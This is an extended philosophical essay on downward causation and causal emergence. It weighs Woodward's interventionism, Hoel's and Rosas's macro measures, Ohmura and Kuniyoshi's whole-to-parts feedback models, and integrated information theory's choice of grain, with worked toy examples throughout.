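2. M supervenes on P without being identical to it, and neither causes the other.
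3. P is a cause of N.

The last two premises imply that P affects N by a route that does not go through M. An intervention on M must therefore be independent of P. But every change in M brings a change in P, so no such intervention is possible, and M does not cause N.

Baumgartner's argument requires weaker assumptions than Kim's. P only has to be a cause of N, not a sufficient one. The argument also doesn't require that effects rarely have two sufficient causes, since Woodward's theory allows for them. Suppose neuron A makes both B and C fire, and either of these is enough to make D fire. An experimenter who can control B and C separately can keep C silent, switch B on and off, and see D switch with it. B and C both count as causes of D even though each is superfluous when the other fires, but nobody can control a decision and its cells separately in this way.

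Shapiro and Sober say that failing an impossible test is no evidence that M is not a cause. Baumgartner answers that Woodward's definition of causation requires that an intervention be possible, and that one cannot simply turn the definition into a conditional. If "X causes Y" meant only that Y would change if someone intervened on X, the claim would be true by default whenever intervening on X was impossible. For example, the first human step on the Moon would count as a cause of Neil Armstrong's step off the lunar module, even though they were the same event.

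In 2008 Woodward suggested that causal claims are ill-defined when the corresponding interventions are impossible. This blocks Baumgartner's argument, but it is little help to someone who thinks that decisions move arms, because it would make that claim ill-defined rather than true.

With a coarse-graining such as the number of firing neurons, though, an experimenter can keep the number at six and change which six fire, but can't change the number while keeping each neuron as it is. Experiments can therefore show whether the details matter once the macro state is fixed, but not whether the macro state matters once the details are fixed.

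### Woodward's relaxed test

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a draft of a paper published in 2015, replied that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* reconstructs the new test. An intervention on M may also change P, and the experimenter must hold all the ordinary confounders fixed, but not P, while checking for an effect on N. If N changes under such an intervention, M is a cause of N. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, defends the same position, because requiring experimenters to hold variables like P fixed would make every upper-level variable causally inert.

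Scientific practice supports Woodward's position. A researcher testing a drug does not try to give it to patients while keeping the chemistry of what they swallow unchanged. Nor would anyone test the effect of total cholesterol while holding both LDL and HDL fixed, since the total could not then change.

Baumgartner shows that leaving P out of the model, so that there is nothing to hold fixed, would ruin the theory. If a model contains the barometer needle and the storm but not the air pressure, someone who lowers the pressure will appear to have intervened on the needle, and the needle will appear to cause the storm. Woodward's exemption avoids this problem because it covers only variables related by supervenience or definition.

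Baumgartner doubts that the cholesterol example carries over to minds. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its two components, whereas the philosophers who appealed to Woodward hold that mental states are not reducible to physical ones. The analogy is very close for Hoel's and Rosas's macro states, however, because a count or a parity is defined from the micro state just as the total is defined from LDL and HDL. The exemption therefore fits these macro states well, but it supports treating them as causes only in the sense that total cholesterol is one, and nobody thinks the total does anything to an artery beyond what LDL and HDL do.

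The relaxed test also cannot determine whether M and P both contribute to the movement or P alone causes it and M merely accompanies P, a distinction that matters to Kim. Since every intervention on M also changes P, both hypotheses predict the same result in every experiment.

The relaxed test can separate good macro variables from bad ones. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* adds the requirement that a macro state have the same effect, or the same probabilities of effects, however the micro level realizes it. The molecules of a gas at a given temperature, for example, can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and almost all of them give the same pressure in a given volume. Woodward does not discuss the toy systems of Hoel and Rosas, but the requirement is easy to check for them.

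| Macro state | Effect | Same for all its micro states? |
|---|---|---|
| Being in state 1, 2 or 3 (four-state system) | Next exact state | Yes |
| A pair of AND gates being "off" | State of the next pair | Yes |
| Being in state 1 or 2 (three-state system with a 0.8 chance) | Next group | No |
| Parity of A and B (XOR system) | Next value of A | Yes |
| Parity of two coins on a table | Next state of one coin | No |
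| Parity of two coins on a table | Later parity | Yes |

The three-state grouping fails even though it had the highest effective information, so a high score on Hoel's 2013 measure does not guarantee a well-defined cause. The parity in the XOR system qualifies as a cause of a change in one of the bits used to compute it, which is downward causation by Woodward's standard. The coins' parity qualifies only as a cause of its own later value. Calling this causation is rather generous, since nobody touches the coins, but it is no stranger than saying that a parked car is here now because it was here a minute ago.

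### Wholes with separate handles

In some biological cases, an experimenter can set a property of the whole without setting the relevant property of the part. Woodward's main example is the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. As in the pacemaker cell, the voltage and the conductance of the membrane's ion channels affect each other. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley separated these two influences with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen value whatever the channels do, and observed how the channels responded. Experimenters can also use molecular techniques to alter the channels while the clamp keeps the voltage constant.

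Woodward proposes a general condition for when two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values in combination with any value of the other. Membrane voltage and channel conductance meet this condition, even though the channels are parts of the membrane. A monkey's rank and its serotonin level also meet it. Moving a low-ranking monkey to a weaker troop raises its rank, and its serotonin rises afterwards. Giving a monkey a drug that raises its serotonin also raises its rank.

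These experiments separate the whole's property from only some of the parts. The voltage depends on the charges on either side of the membrane, so the clamp can change it only by moving charge. A monkey's rank likewise depends on the other monkeys in the troop. The clamp shows that a property of the membrane acts on the channels, but it does not show that a macro state acts over and above the complete micro state.

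Woodward agrees with his critics that talk of a whole causing its parts is incoherent in many of the cases they discuss. He insists that causes are variables, such as a voltage, not things, such as a membrane.

Carl Craver and William Bechtel argued in 2007 that apparent downward causation combines two ordinary relations. As Amin explains their view in *The Philosopher's Error*, the relation between a whole and its parts is constitution, and causation runs only within a level. A decision to raise an arm, for example, consists in the firing of certain cells, which causes other cells to fire and a muscle to contract. Saying that the decision acts on the muscle is a harmless shorthand for what Craver and Bechtel call "mechanistically mediated effects". They argue that the relation between a whole and its parts cannot be causal, because the two are not distinct, exist at the same time and depend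 on each other. In Craver's own example, the movements of a heart's chambers realize its beating but do not cause it.

One could also describe the clamp experiment in terms of its parts. The charges on either side of the membrane make up the voltage, and those charges act on the channels. The experiment is consistent with this description, though Woodward's variables are still more practical for a physiologist.

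The problem of separate manipulation also arose for Craver's account of how scientists identify the parts of a mechanism. His criterion, mutual manipulability, was that changing a component changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the component. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that no intervention on the whole can meet Woodward's original conditions, since what the whole does supervenes on what the components do.

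Craver and colleagues revised the criterion in 2021. Under the revised version, an experimenter intervenes on the conditions that start a process, for example by tapping a worm on the head to make it move, and then looks for changes in the components between input and output. This intervention is legitimate, but Baumgartner and Casini point out that the tap changes the input to the worm's locomotion, not the way the worm turns inputs into movements. The result is an ordinary causal chain from input through components to output, with no downward step.

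Amin thinks that constitution and downward causation can coexist if a whole constrains its parts, as riverbanks constrain a river. His example is a study of the brain's large-scale wiring by Weninger and colleagues, who compared a model of the real wiring with a randomized version that kept the same overall distribution of connections. They found that moving the brain from one pattern of activity to another took less energy with the real wiring. This is good evidence that the architecture matters. However, randomizing the wiring changes which regions connect to which, and these connections are relations among the parts. A reductionist who includes them in the micro state can accept the result.

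### Taking the macro state out of the equations

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject Woodward's relaxed test because they think it was relaxed only to admit supervenient causes. They require that a cause be able to change without directly changing its effect, and that some mechanism then transmit the change to the effect. A brain recording such as an EEG does not qualify, because it cannot change unless neural activity changes too.

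They also give the objection a mathematical form. Let x be the micro state, let v be everything else that affects the system, and let the macro state be X = b(x). If the law for the micro state mentions only x and v, they call X an epiphenomenon. Their lemma deals with laws that mention X as well:

x′ = p(x, v, X) = p(x, v, b(x)) = p′(x, v).

Since X always equals b(x), we can substitute b(x) for X and write the law without X. Describing how the micro state changes then doesn't require the macro state, and Ohmura and colleagues conclude that the macro state has no causal power. They also allow X to be a function with its own inputs, but the substitution works the same way.

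The lemma is unnecessary for Hoel's macro states, because the micro-level transition matrix does not refer to them. In the four-state system, one could rewrite the rules for states 1, 2 and 3 as a single rule about the group, but the lemma would then remove the group again. The argument also applies to systems with noise if one substitutes in the transition probabilities.

The lemma matters more for Rosas's account. In the XOR system, the natural equation A′ = V, where V is the parity of A and B, appears to be a law in which a macro feature sets the state of a part. Substituting for V removes the macro feature and leaves A′ = A XOR B. Rosas's 2020 theory also allows noisy readings, which are not functions of x, so the substitution does not cover them. But his definition of supervenience has the same consequence, because it rules out any predictive gain over the complete micro state.

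Ohmura and colleagues anticipate an obvious counterexample: cells contain mechanisms that respond to pH, temperature and osmotic pressure, all of which are coarse-grained quantities. They say their lemma is compatible with the existence of such mechanisms, but that these quantities lack autonomy and so make no difference to the debate about epiphenomena. This is a demanding standard. An enzyme that stops working above a certain temperature is responding to temperature in the usual scientific sense, yet temperature counts as an epiphenomenon, as does the power of one of Flack's macaques.

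### Whether removal shows that it does nothing

A defender of macro causes can accept the algebra but deny that eliminating a variable from the equations shows that it is causally irrelevant. Suppose a switch closes a relay, and the relay turns on a lamp. As long as the relay copies the switch, one can write the lamp's state in terms of the switch alone. But the relay is still a cause of the light, because holding it open keeps the lamp dark whatever the switch does.

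The same substitution can also remove B, which Ohmura and colleagues would not welcome. The value of A and the parity of A and B together describe the XOR system completely. Since they determine B, one can rewrite every law in terms of A and the parity, without B. If being removable in this way showed that a quantity lacks causal power, B would lack it just as the parity would. Ohmura and colleagues can reply that B is a physical quantity and the parity is not, but then their conclusion depends on that judgment and not on the substitution.

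Removing the symbol V from the XOR rule does not change the rule's dependence on parity. Flipping both inputs leaves the next value of A unchanged, while flipping either one alone reverses it. In the system of two coins, nothing responds to parity. The lemma puts both systems in the same class, but Woodward's requirement that all micro versions have the same effect distinguishes them. That distinction is more useful to anyone trying to understand or control a system.

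The relay comparison is limited because an experimenter can hold the relay open while the switch is closed, but cannot give A and B different values while keeping their parity even. The relay counts as a cause because an experimenter can break its link with the switch. No experimenter can break the link between parity and the values of A and B, because it holds by definition. The defence therefore works if a cause is whatever makes a difference to an effect, as Woodward thinks, but fails if a higher-level cause must also be free to vary while the lower level stays the same. Ohmura and colleagues want that freedom, so their dual-laws model gives the higher level a variable that is not a function of the micro state.

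### Intervening, predicting and choosing a scale

Ohmura and colleagues also class Hoel's and Rosas's methods as ways of extracting information structures from data, and cite Pearl's view that probabilities alone cannot express causal relations. This misdescribes Hoel's method, because effective information is defined using interventions, whether or not its weighting of them is justified. But its macro interventions meet only Woodward's relaxed standard, and the lemma still applies to them.

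The criticism is fairer when applied to Rosas, or at least to most uses of his measures. His formulas can use probabilities from interventions, but studies such as the one on macaques use passive observation, so their results are evidence about prediction.

Yurchenko (2025) argues this point in *Causation, Information, and Synergy in the Multiscale Brain Hierarchy* and rejects downward causation altogether. Yurchenko objects that a flock's centre of mass, the macro feature in Rosas's flocking study, may lie in empty space, where nothing happens that could cause anything. Temperature, too, can be an excellent predictor without having any causal power.

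Yurchenko proposes instead that causation runs within each scale and never between scales. On this account, a cause is a momentary state of a system that leads to a later state. The birds form many interacting chains of such states, because each bird responds to six or seven neighbours. The flock as a whole forms a single chain, in which each state leads to the next. Yurchenko's "Causal Equivalence Principle" implies that neither scale is privileged and that each has its own causal structure, which cannot be derived from the structure at another scale. If this is right, Hoel's search for the causally strongest scale is as misguided as the reductionist's preference for the smallest.

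This has some appeal, since scientists do study causes at many scales without first working out the underlying physics. But Yurchenko's view relies on a very narrow idea of a cause. On this view, smoking is only a "reason" for lung cancer and does not cause it, because a habit and a disease are not momentary events. The complaint about the centre of mass is also weaker than it looks, because an average position is a state of the flock wherever the point falls, and Yurchenko accepts states of the flock as causes.

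Yurchenko holds that the joint effect of several events is the sum of their separate effects, and infers that every large-scale event breaks down into simultaneous small-scale ones. This rule fails for an AND gate. If both inputs are off, turning on either one alone does not change the output, but turning on both does. Neurons that fire only when enough inputs arrive together behave similarly, so the argument for treating all scales equally is weakest for the brain, which it was meant to explain.

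## The alternative in which a whole regulates its parts by feedback

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi find that Hoel and Rosas lack a whole that changes the mechanism of its own parts, so they designed a model that has one. The model uses negative feedback, as a thermostat does. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* explains that a sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares it with the desired temperature, and a heater runs until the difference is too small to matter.

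However, somebody has to choose an ordinary thermostat's target temperature, so the target comes from outside the system. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi want a target that a system can define using only its own parts, and they think algebra can provide one.

### An equation as the target

In their 2024 paper, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi divide the brain into modules, each a network of neurons and synapses. They cite columns of cells in the cortex and groups of cells that store a memory as signs that real brains have such modules. Each module computes a mathematical function from its inputs to its outputs, and this function supervenes on the module's neurons and synapses. These functions make up the macro level, and the synaptic weights, which are the strengths of the connections, make up the micro level.

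A single function gives the system nothing to aim at, because the only equation it can form by itself is f = f. Two functions can be related in many ways. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's main example is commutativity,

f₁f₂ = f₂f₁,

which means that applying the two functions in either order gives the same result. Putting on a hat and a scarf is commutative, but putting on socks and shoes is not. For an input x, the error is the squared difference between the two orders:

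E = (f₁f₂(x) − f₂f₁(x))².

Each weight W then changes in the direction that reduces the error,

ΔW = −η ∂E/∂W,

where η, the feedback gain, sets the size of the correction.

Suppose f₁ multiplies an input x by a, and f₂ adds b. Adding first gives ax + ab, and multiplying first gives ax + b, so the results differ by (a − 1)b for any x. If a is 2 and b is 1, the difference is 1. One correction with a gain of 0.1 changes a to 1.8 and b to 0.8, which reduces the difference to 0.64.

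Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue that feedback involves two events, observing an error and reducing it, which can happen at different levels. The error is a relation between functions, while the correction takes place in the synapses. Because the observation comes first, the whole does not have to act on its parts at the same instant that they compose it. And because the neurons make the correction themselves, the whole is not a rival cause of it. This is how the model is supposed to avoid Kim's worry about effects with two sufficient causes.

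They also say that the equation cannot be described at the micro level alone, but in the small example it can. The two functions commute when (a − 1)b = 0, and a changes by the rule Δa = −2η(a − 1)b², whose only variables are the weights. The functions explain why anyone would choose this rule, but they aren't needed to predict the changes it produces.

### The letter experiment

To show that the mechanism works, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi trained an artificial neural network on 32-by-32-pixel colour images of the 26 letters of the alphabet. The letters came in 12 fonts and 7 colours, and the brightness of the colours varied at random.

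Two encoders each compressed an image into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the image from both sets. For a random pair of images, x and y, the function f₁ replaced x's first set with y's, and f₂ replaced the second. Doing both should turn x into y, but the network decoded an image after the first replacement and re-encoded it before the second, so the order could matter. If one set described only the letter and the other only its colour, a red A could become a blue B through either a red B or a blue A.

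The network learned by reducing

loss = reconstruction error + gain × commutativity error.

The reconstruction error measured how badly the decoder rebuilt y from y's own numbers. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi compared a gain of 1 with a gain of 0, which switched off the commutativity term. Both versions started from the same weights and trained for 400 passes through the data.

With a gain of 1, the commutativity error converged toward zero, and its median was 0.000176. With a gain of 0, the error rose during training, and its median was 0.056, about 320 times higher. There were 100 samples in each condition, and the two sets of errors did not overlap at all. (The Mann–Whitney U statistic was 10,000, the highest possible value for two groups of 100.)

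In *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism*, published in *Frontiers in Psychology* in May 2026, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi report the same experiment with the same figures. They call it the first working model of whole-to-parts causation.

### What a loss term can show

Gradient descent, the training method used here, reduces whatever error the programmer gives it, so, as expected, the commutativity error was lower when the network was trained to reduce it. The result confirms that the network was flexible enough to satisfy the equation, but a term that rewarded bluer images would also have changed the weights.

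The target in supervised learning is a set of labels, and in predictive learning it is data from another time. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi class both as external causes. Commutativity needs no external target, because the network can compare its own functions with each other. This difference is real, but engineers already train pairs of image-translation networks so that translating an image and then translating it back returns the original, which is also an equation between functions.

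The network also relies on an external reference. A decoder that produced the same image every time would satisfy the commutativity equation. Similarly, further corrections in the example with a and b push a toward 1 and b toward 0, where neither function has any effect. In the letter experiment, the reconstruction term prevents this kind of collapse by comparing the output with y, which is an external reference by the paper's definition.

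The training program did the observing. It applied the functions in both orders, subtracted the results and worked out a correction for each weight. A brain would need circuits that hold one result while computing the other and deliver the difference to the right synapses. If those circuits lie outside the modules they correct, they do not meet Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's test of shared physical entities.

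A more serious problem comes from the later work of Ohmura and colleagues, who argued in January 2026 that the functions are epiphenomena if the equation never changes. In that case, the micro state and the input determine the error, so the lemma they use against other macro states also removes the error from the laws. The equation in the letter experiment stays the same throughout training, so by this later standard the working model of 2024 has no causally effective macro level. Switching the gain between 1 and 0 does show that the equation makes a difference to the weights, but the experimenters made that change from outside, between runs.

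### The dual-laws model

The dual-laws model adds a law that changes the equation. *Why Consciousness Should Explain Physical Phenomena* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2025) introduced the general idea, and the mathematical version followed in 2026. Each module has an index number, and an index sequence lists which functions to combine and in what order. The sequence [1, 2] stands for f₁f₂, so the pair [1, 2] and [2, 1] gives the commutativity equation, f₁f₂ = f₂f₁. Changing the pair to [1, 1] and [2] gives f₁f₁ = f₂, which requires that applying f₁ twice have the same effect as applying f₂ once.

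Leaving out the body and the environment, the two laws are

x′ = p(x, error)

c′ = P(c, w).

Here x is the state of the neurons and synapses in the modules, c is the set of index sequences, and w is the state of whatever else helps to change the sequences. The second law works more slowly than the first, so the synapses have time to satisfy one equation before another replaces it. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call the process self-referential feedback control because the functions that define the error belong to the same modules that the error changes.

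The independent cause in this model is a change in the index sequence. Module 1 is still module 1 after its synapses change, so its number does not supervene on its synapses. An experimenter could in principle change the sequence while leaving every synapse as it was, then watch the synapses adjust. This meets the strict standard for an intervention, which no count or parity can meet.

*Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) applies the dual-laws model to psychology. Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (Type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2). In the model, a system can reduce its error by adjusting its neurons and synapses to fit the equation, which the paper identifies with Type 1, or by choosing another equation, which it identifies with Type 2.

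This would explain why Type 1 has to be faster, since a system that kept changing its goals before it could reach them would never achieve any. It would also explain why Type 2 is necessary. If a system has selected one equation that requires movement to the right and another that requires movement to the left, no adjustment of the synapses can satisfy both. Psychologists had already described these features, so the model's ability to explain them is weak evidence for it. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi also acknowledge that the two processes will be hard to separate in experiments because they share most of their circuits.

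### A miniature version

Three modules, each of which takes in one bit and puts out one bit, are enough to show how the model works. Module 1 has one synapse, s₁. It passes the bit on unchanged if s₁ is 0 and reverses it if s₁ is 1. Module 2 works the same way with a synapse s₂. Module 3 always reverses the bit.

The pair of sequences [1] and [2] requires modules 1 and 2 to do the same thing. The pair [1] and [3, 2] requires module 1 to do what module 2 followed by module 3 does, so modules 1 and 2 must do opposite things. Let c be 0 when the first equation is in force and 1 when the second is. At each step c has a 0.1 chance of switching, which serves as its own law. The error is 0 if the equation holds and 1 if it fails:

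error = s₁ XOR s₂ XOR c.

Feedback reverses s₂ whenever the error is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone, while s₁ never changes. If both synapses are 0, switching c from 0 to 1 makes the modules violate the equation. Feedback then changes s₂ to 1 at the next step, so the change in the equation changes how a module responds to its input.

### From rejecting coarse-graining to using it

In 2024, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi described their macro components as functions, "not coarse-grained variables". The first version of their 2025 paper similarly said that its macro states were not derived from micro states. By January 2026, Ohmura and colleagues were describing their higher level as coarse-grained. They also introduced a "bridge function", X = b(x), that derives each function from the state of its module, much as Hoel and Rosas derive a macro state from a micro state. The dual-process paper of February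 2026 says that coarse-graining has been "generalized from physical states to functions". The article published in May still criticizes Hoel and Rosas for using coarse-grained summaries.

The current version of this account represents macro states as functions, and contrasts this with other researchers' use of vectors, or lists of numbers. Adding vectors gives the same result in any order, but the order in which one applies functions can matter, so an equation like f₁f₂ = f₂f₁ is informative only for functions.

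This is a sensible reason for using functions, but functions are still summaries. In the miniature system, one can describe module 1 by listing its outputs for the inputs 0 and 1. The list is (0, 1) if the module passes the bit on and (1, 0) if it reverses it, and either list is a vector. In a large network, many settings of the weights can compute the same function, just as many firing patterns can give the same count. Anyone who treats a count as only a summary of the neurons should therefore treat a function as only a summary of the weights.

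Ohmura and Kuniyoshi have also made a more important change, to what they identify as the cause. In 2024, the cause was an error defined by functions that supervene on the synapses. The latest version of *Why Consciousness Should Explain Physical Phenomena* says that the states of the coarse-grained level are index sequences, and that these are "not supervenient entities". The functions still define the error, but the independent cause is no longer a property of the whole that the neurons and synapses compose.

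### Where the index sequence is stored

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that a physical system has to store its index sequence somewhere. *Causal Stance* says that the higher level includes "other physical entities" that select and order the functions. The May article says that changing the equation requires neural circuits "outside of the whole-parts hierarchy".

In the miniature system, that means c is a third stored bit. Substituting the formula for the error into the feedback rule gives

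s₂′ = s₂ XOR (s₁ XOR s₂ XOR c) = s₁ XOR c.

The description no longer includes the functions, the equation or the error, only two stored bits that set a third. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi grant more generally that the dual-laws model can be rewritten as a single-level dynamical system, x′ = f_c(x), in which the rule for x depends on c, and physical states determine c.

If the storage for c counts as one of the parts, one part is changing another, and the complete micro state determines what happens next, apart from the chance in c's switching. If it does not count, c is independent of the parts only in the way that the motor cortex is independent of a muscle. The functions share their physical entities with the synapses, as the authors require, but the index sequence, which is what varies independently, does not.

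Similarly, a programmable thermostat stores a schedule that changes the target temperature during the day, so the target comes from inside the house. Nobody would say that the house as a whole therefore acts on its rooms. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi could reply that an index sequence has an effect only through the functions it combines, which belong to the whole. But the schedule also has an effect only through a comparison with the room's temperature, which is a property of all the air in the room.

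The separate circuits also raise the question of what controls them. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi recognize that this could lead to an infinite regress, in which every controller needs a further controller. They answer that wholes and parts cannot form an endless series of levels, because each level is coarser than the one below. That limits the number of levels, but it doesn't explain what governs the circuits at the top. They leave the principle by which a system chooses its equations to future work.

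They also think it reasonable to assume that lower-level influences help select the index sequence. The sequence could still be a cause, since causes usually have causes of their own. But if the state of the synapses helps select the next equation, the law for the index sequences depends on what happens at the lower level.

### The physical stance and the causal stance

The paper's main reply is that rewriting the model as a single-level system hides its causes without removing them. It takes the term "physical stance" from Daniel Dennett and uses it for descriptions in the language of physics. It adds a "causal stance", which describes what one can change by changing something else.

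Newton's second law, f = ma, relates force, mass and acceleration but does not specify which is the cause. An engineer normally changes an object's acceleration by changing the force on it, and Pearl's notation marks this direction with an assignment sign, a := f/m. In the miniature system, the equation s₂′ = s₁ XOR c can equally well be written as c = s₁ XOR s₂′. But changing c changes the later value of s₂, while changing that later value does not affect the earlier c. The assignment s₂′ := s₁ XOR c records this direction, which the equation omits.

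The distinction lets Ohmura and Kuniyoshi separate two claims that they say Kim treats as one: physical determinism, the claim that physical states fix later physical states, and causal closure, the claim that physical events have only physical causes. They hold that physics requires physical determinism but has no way to express causal closure, because its laws do not define causes.

They therefore use "physical" in two senses. Everything in the model is "P-physical", meaning that physics can describe it. In the causal stance, they divide the same system into a "C-physical" level, which contains the neurons and synapses, and a "C-mental" level, which contains the law for the index sequences. Since the sequences affect the synapses, the C-physical level is not causally closed, even though the P-physical description is deterministic.

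Ohmura and Kuniyoshi present this as a reconstruction of anomalous monism, which the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed in 1970. Davidson held that mental events cause physical events and that causes fall under strict laws, but that no strict laws predict or explain mental events. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi allow for mental laws, as long as these can differ from person to person. They assign the strict laws to the physical stance and the looser ones to the causal stance, so the two do not conflict.

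Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are right that a deterministic equation does not show the direction of causation. But their conclusion about closure depends on how they divide the system. The C-physical level fails to be closed only because it leaves out the circuits that store the index sequence. With those circuits included, every cause in the miniature system is physical in the causal stance too. They say that causal asymmetry justifies the division, but s₁, an ordinary synapse, also affects s₂ without being affected by it.

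It is also hard to say what the C-mental states are. *Causal Stance* requires them to supervene on C-physical states. The functions meet this requirement, but by the paper's lemma, functions alone are epiphenomena. The lemma does not apply to the index sequences, because they do *not* supervene on the states of the modules. One could make them supervene by counting their storage as C-physical, but then nobody could change a sequence while holding the whole C-physical level fixed. Ohmura and colleagues find this same problem in every other macro state.

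### Whether Hoel or Rosas could use the same reply

Hoel could use the distinction between determination and causation, because effective information is defined by interventions and so already belongs to the causal stance. He can agree that the micro state fixes what happens next but deny that this identifies the cause. Rosas can say the same, but only where the probabilities in his formulas come from interventions.

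This makes it hard for Ohmura and Kuniyoshi to treat a rewritten equation as decisive. They argue that a macro state has no causal power if it can be removed from the micro-level law, yet they regard the single-level version of their own model as harmless. Their best defence is that an experimenter can change an index sequence, but not a count, independently of the lower level. The argument against Hoel and Rosas then depends only on independent intervention, not on whether the laws can be rewritten.

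Hoel and Rosas can still analyze a dual-laws system by including the stored sequence in the micro state. The following figures come from applying their definitions to the miniature system, which has eight states when the sequence is included.

To apply Rosas's measure, suppose that s₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the system has been running for some time. The feature s₁ XOR c gives 1 bit of information about the next value of s₂. Neither s₁ nor c alone gives any, but the present value of s₂ gives 0.53 bits because c seldom switches. Δ is therefore 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits, which counts as downward causation. But under this measure, the cause is the combination of s₁ and c, not the equation.

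Under Hoel's 2013 theory, there is no causal emergence here, because the micro level has 2 bits of effective information and no grouping has more. The revised score, CP, rises from 0.67 at the micro level to 1 for the grouping that records only s₁. That grouping is perfectly reliable because s₁ never changes, but it leaves out the equation and the synapse it controls.

Neither theory identifies c as the cause Ohmura and Kuniyoshi have in mind. An experimenter could find this cause by switching c and watching s₂, but the same experiment would work just as well if c were described as one more part of the system.

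## What the dispute means for theories of consciousness

A theory that explains consciousness by causal structure must specify the level of that structure, and the choice of level can change which things count as conscious. Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, selects the level with the most causal power over itself. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi instead tie consciousness to feedback from a whole to its parts. The two theories differ on where consciousness occurs and what it does.

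### The grain with the most integrated information

IIT starts from features that its supporters think every experience has. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) hold that an experience is specific and unified, with definite borders and "a particular spatio-temporal grain". They then look for physical systems with matching properties. Grain here means the size of a system's units and the length of its time steps.

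For IIT, to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, meaning that other things can change you and you can change them. This power is intrinsic when a system has it over itself. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) measures it with a quantity written φₛ, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Take the system in its current state, and find the previous state and the next state that it specifies most strongly.
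2. Split the system by replacing the connections between its parts with noise, and work out how much the probabilities of those states fall.
3. Try every split, and keep the one that makes the least difference after allowing for the number of connections cut.
4. Compare the result for causes with the result for effects. The smaller one is φₛ.

A chain of elements that passes signals in only one direction scores zero, because cutting all the connections that run the other way loses nothing.

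A set of units is conscious only if its φₛ is higher than that of every overlapping set, at any grain. Such a set is called a complex. The rule is meant to explain why a person is conscious and a nation is not, since a nation's φₛ is presumably lower than that of the brains in it. It also implies that if a group of people ever became so integrated that its φₛ exceeded that of its members' brains, those brains would stop being conscious separately.

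*Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi, 2016) combined this rule with the 2013 work on causal emergence, using Φ, the measure from the 2014 version of IIT. One of its networks consists of the four noisy AND gates from the 2013 paper, A, B, C and D. A and B each turn on for certain if C and D are both on, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. C and D respond to A and B in the same way.

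In an early version of the paper, Φ is 0.11 when all four gates are off. Grouping the gates into two pairs, each treated as a macro unit that is on only when both its gates are on, raises Φ to 0.6. The macro units are more reliable than the gates, since a macro unit that is off leaves the other off with probability 0.91.

Hoel and his coauthors then added two more gates, E and F, with weak connections to the first four. At the micro level, all six gates form the best system, with a Φ of 0.17. At the macro level, the best system consists of only the original two pairs, and its Φ is still 0.6. By the theory's own rule, someone who analyzed only the micro level would wrongly count E and F as part of a conscious system.

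Φ can also fall and then rise as the description gets coarser. In slides called *Macro vs. Micro*, Albantakis (2016) shows a network with a Φ of 0.453 when described as 55 gates, 0.080 as 20 macro units and 2.33 as five. A search that stopped when grouping first lowered Φ would miss the highest value.

### What counts as a unit

The 2026 paper *Intrinsic units*, by Marshall, Findlay, Albantakis and Tononi, extends φₛ to macro levels and limits what may serve as a macro unit. Each unit must itself be integrated, with a higher φₛ than any smaller system one could build from its constituents. Without this condition, a theorist could group elements that barely interact into units and find integration among the units that the elements lacked.

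In one example, the two elements in each pair are almost unconnected. Each pair has a φₛ of 0.005, lower than the 0.024 of each element alone, so the pairs do not qualify. They qualify once the connections are strong enough.

An intrinsic unit must also have exactly two states. Marshall and his coauthors argue that a third state would bring the unit's internal workings into the macro level, where the test of integration cannot cover them. The groups in the 2013 neuron-like system had three states (inhibited, receptive and bursting), so they would not meet this requirement.

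| | Effective information (2013) | Φ across grains (2016) | φₛ with intrinsic units (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States considered | Average over all states | Current state | Current state |
| Test of integration | None | Cuts between micro elements | Cuts between the system's own units |
| Must each macro unit be integrated? | No | No | Yes |
| States of a macro unit | Any number | Two, for simplicity | Two, as a requirement |

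The smallest example in the paper shows how much these differences matter. It has two gates, A and B. Each turns on with probability 0.95 if both are on now, and with probability 0.05 or 0.06 otherwise. When both are off, cutting the connections between them lowers each gate's chance of staying off only from 0.95 to 0.945, so φₛ is just 0.005. If the pair becomes a single unit that is on only when both gates are on, then

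φₛ = 0.911 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547) ≈ 0.788.

Here 0.997 is the chance that the unit stays off, and 0.547 is the chance of finding it off after setting it on and off equally often. If it is off now, 0.911 is the chance that it was off before.

The paper reports the two values of φₛ but not the comparisons that follow, which apply the published definitions to the same gates. By the 2013 measure, the macro level scores only slightly higher than the micro level, at 0.75 bits against 0.71. The gap in φₛ is much larger because φₛ is calculated for the current state alone, and the connections between two AND gates matter very little while both are off.

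If both gates are on, cutting those connections lowers each gate's chance of staying on from 0.95 to 0.5. In this state, the pair of separate gates has a higher φₛ than the macro unit, about 1.67 compared with 0.90. IIT allows the result to depend on the state, because it defines a complex as a set of units in a particular state. But the grain of experience could then change from moment to moment while the wiring stays the same, which fits poorly with the idea that a brain has one characteristic grain. The grain may be steadier in larger systems.

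Aaronson's objection about weights applies here too. *Intrinsic units* sets macro states equally often, even if this weights the micro states unequally. If the macro states are instead given the weights that would result from setting micro states equally often, the macro unit's φₛ falls from 0.79 to 0.36. That is still far above 0.005, so unequal weighting accounts for only part of the macro advantage in this case.

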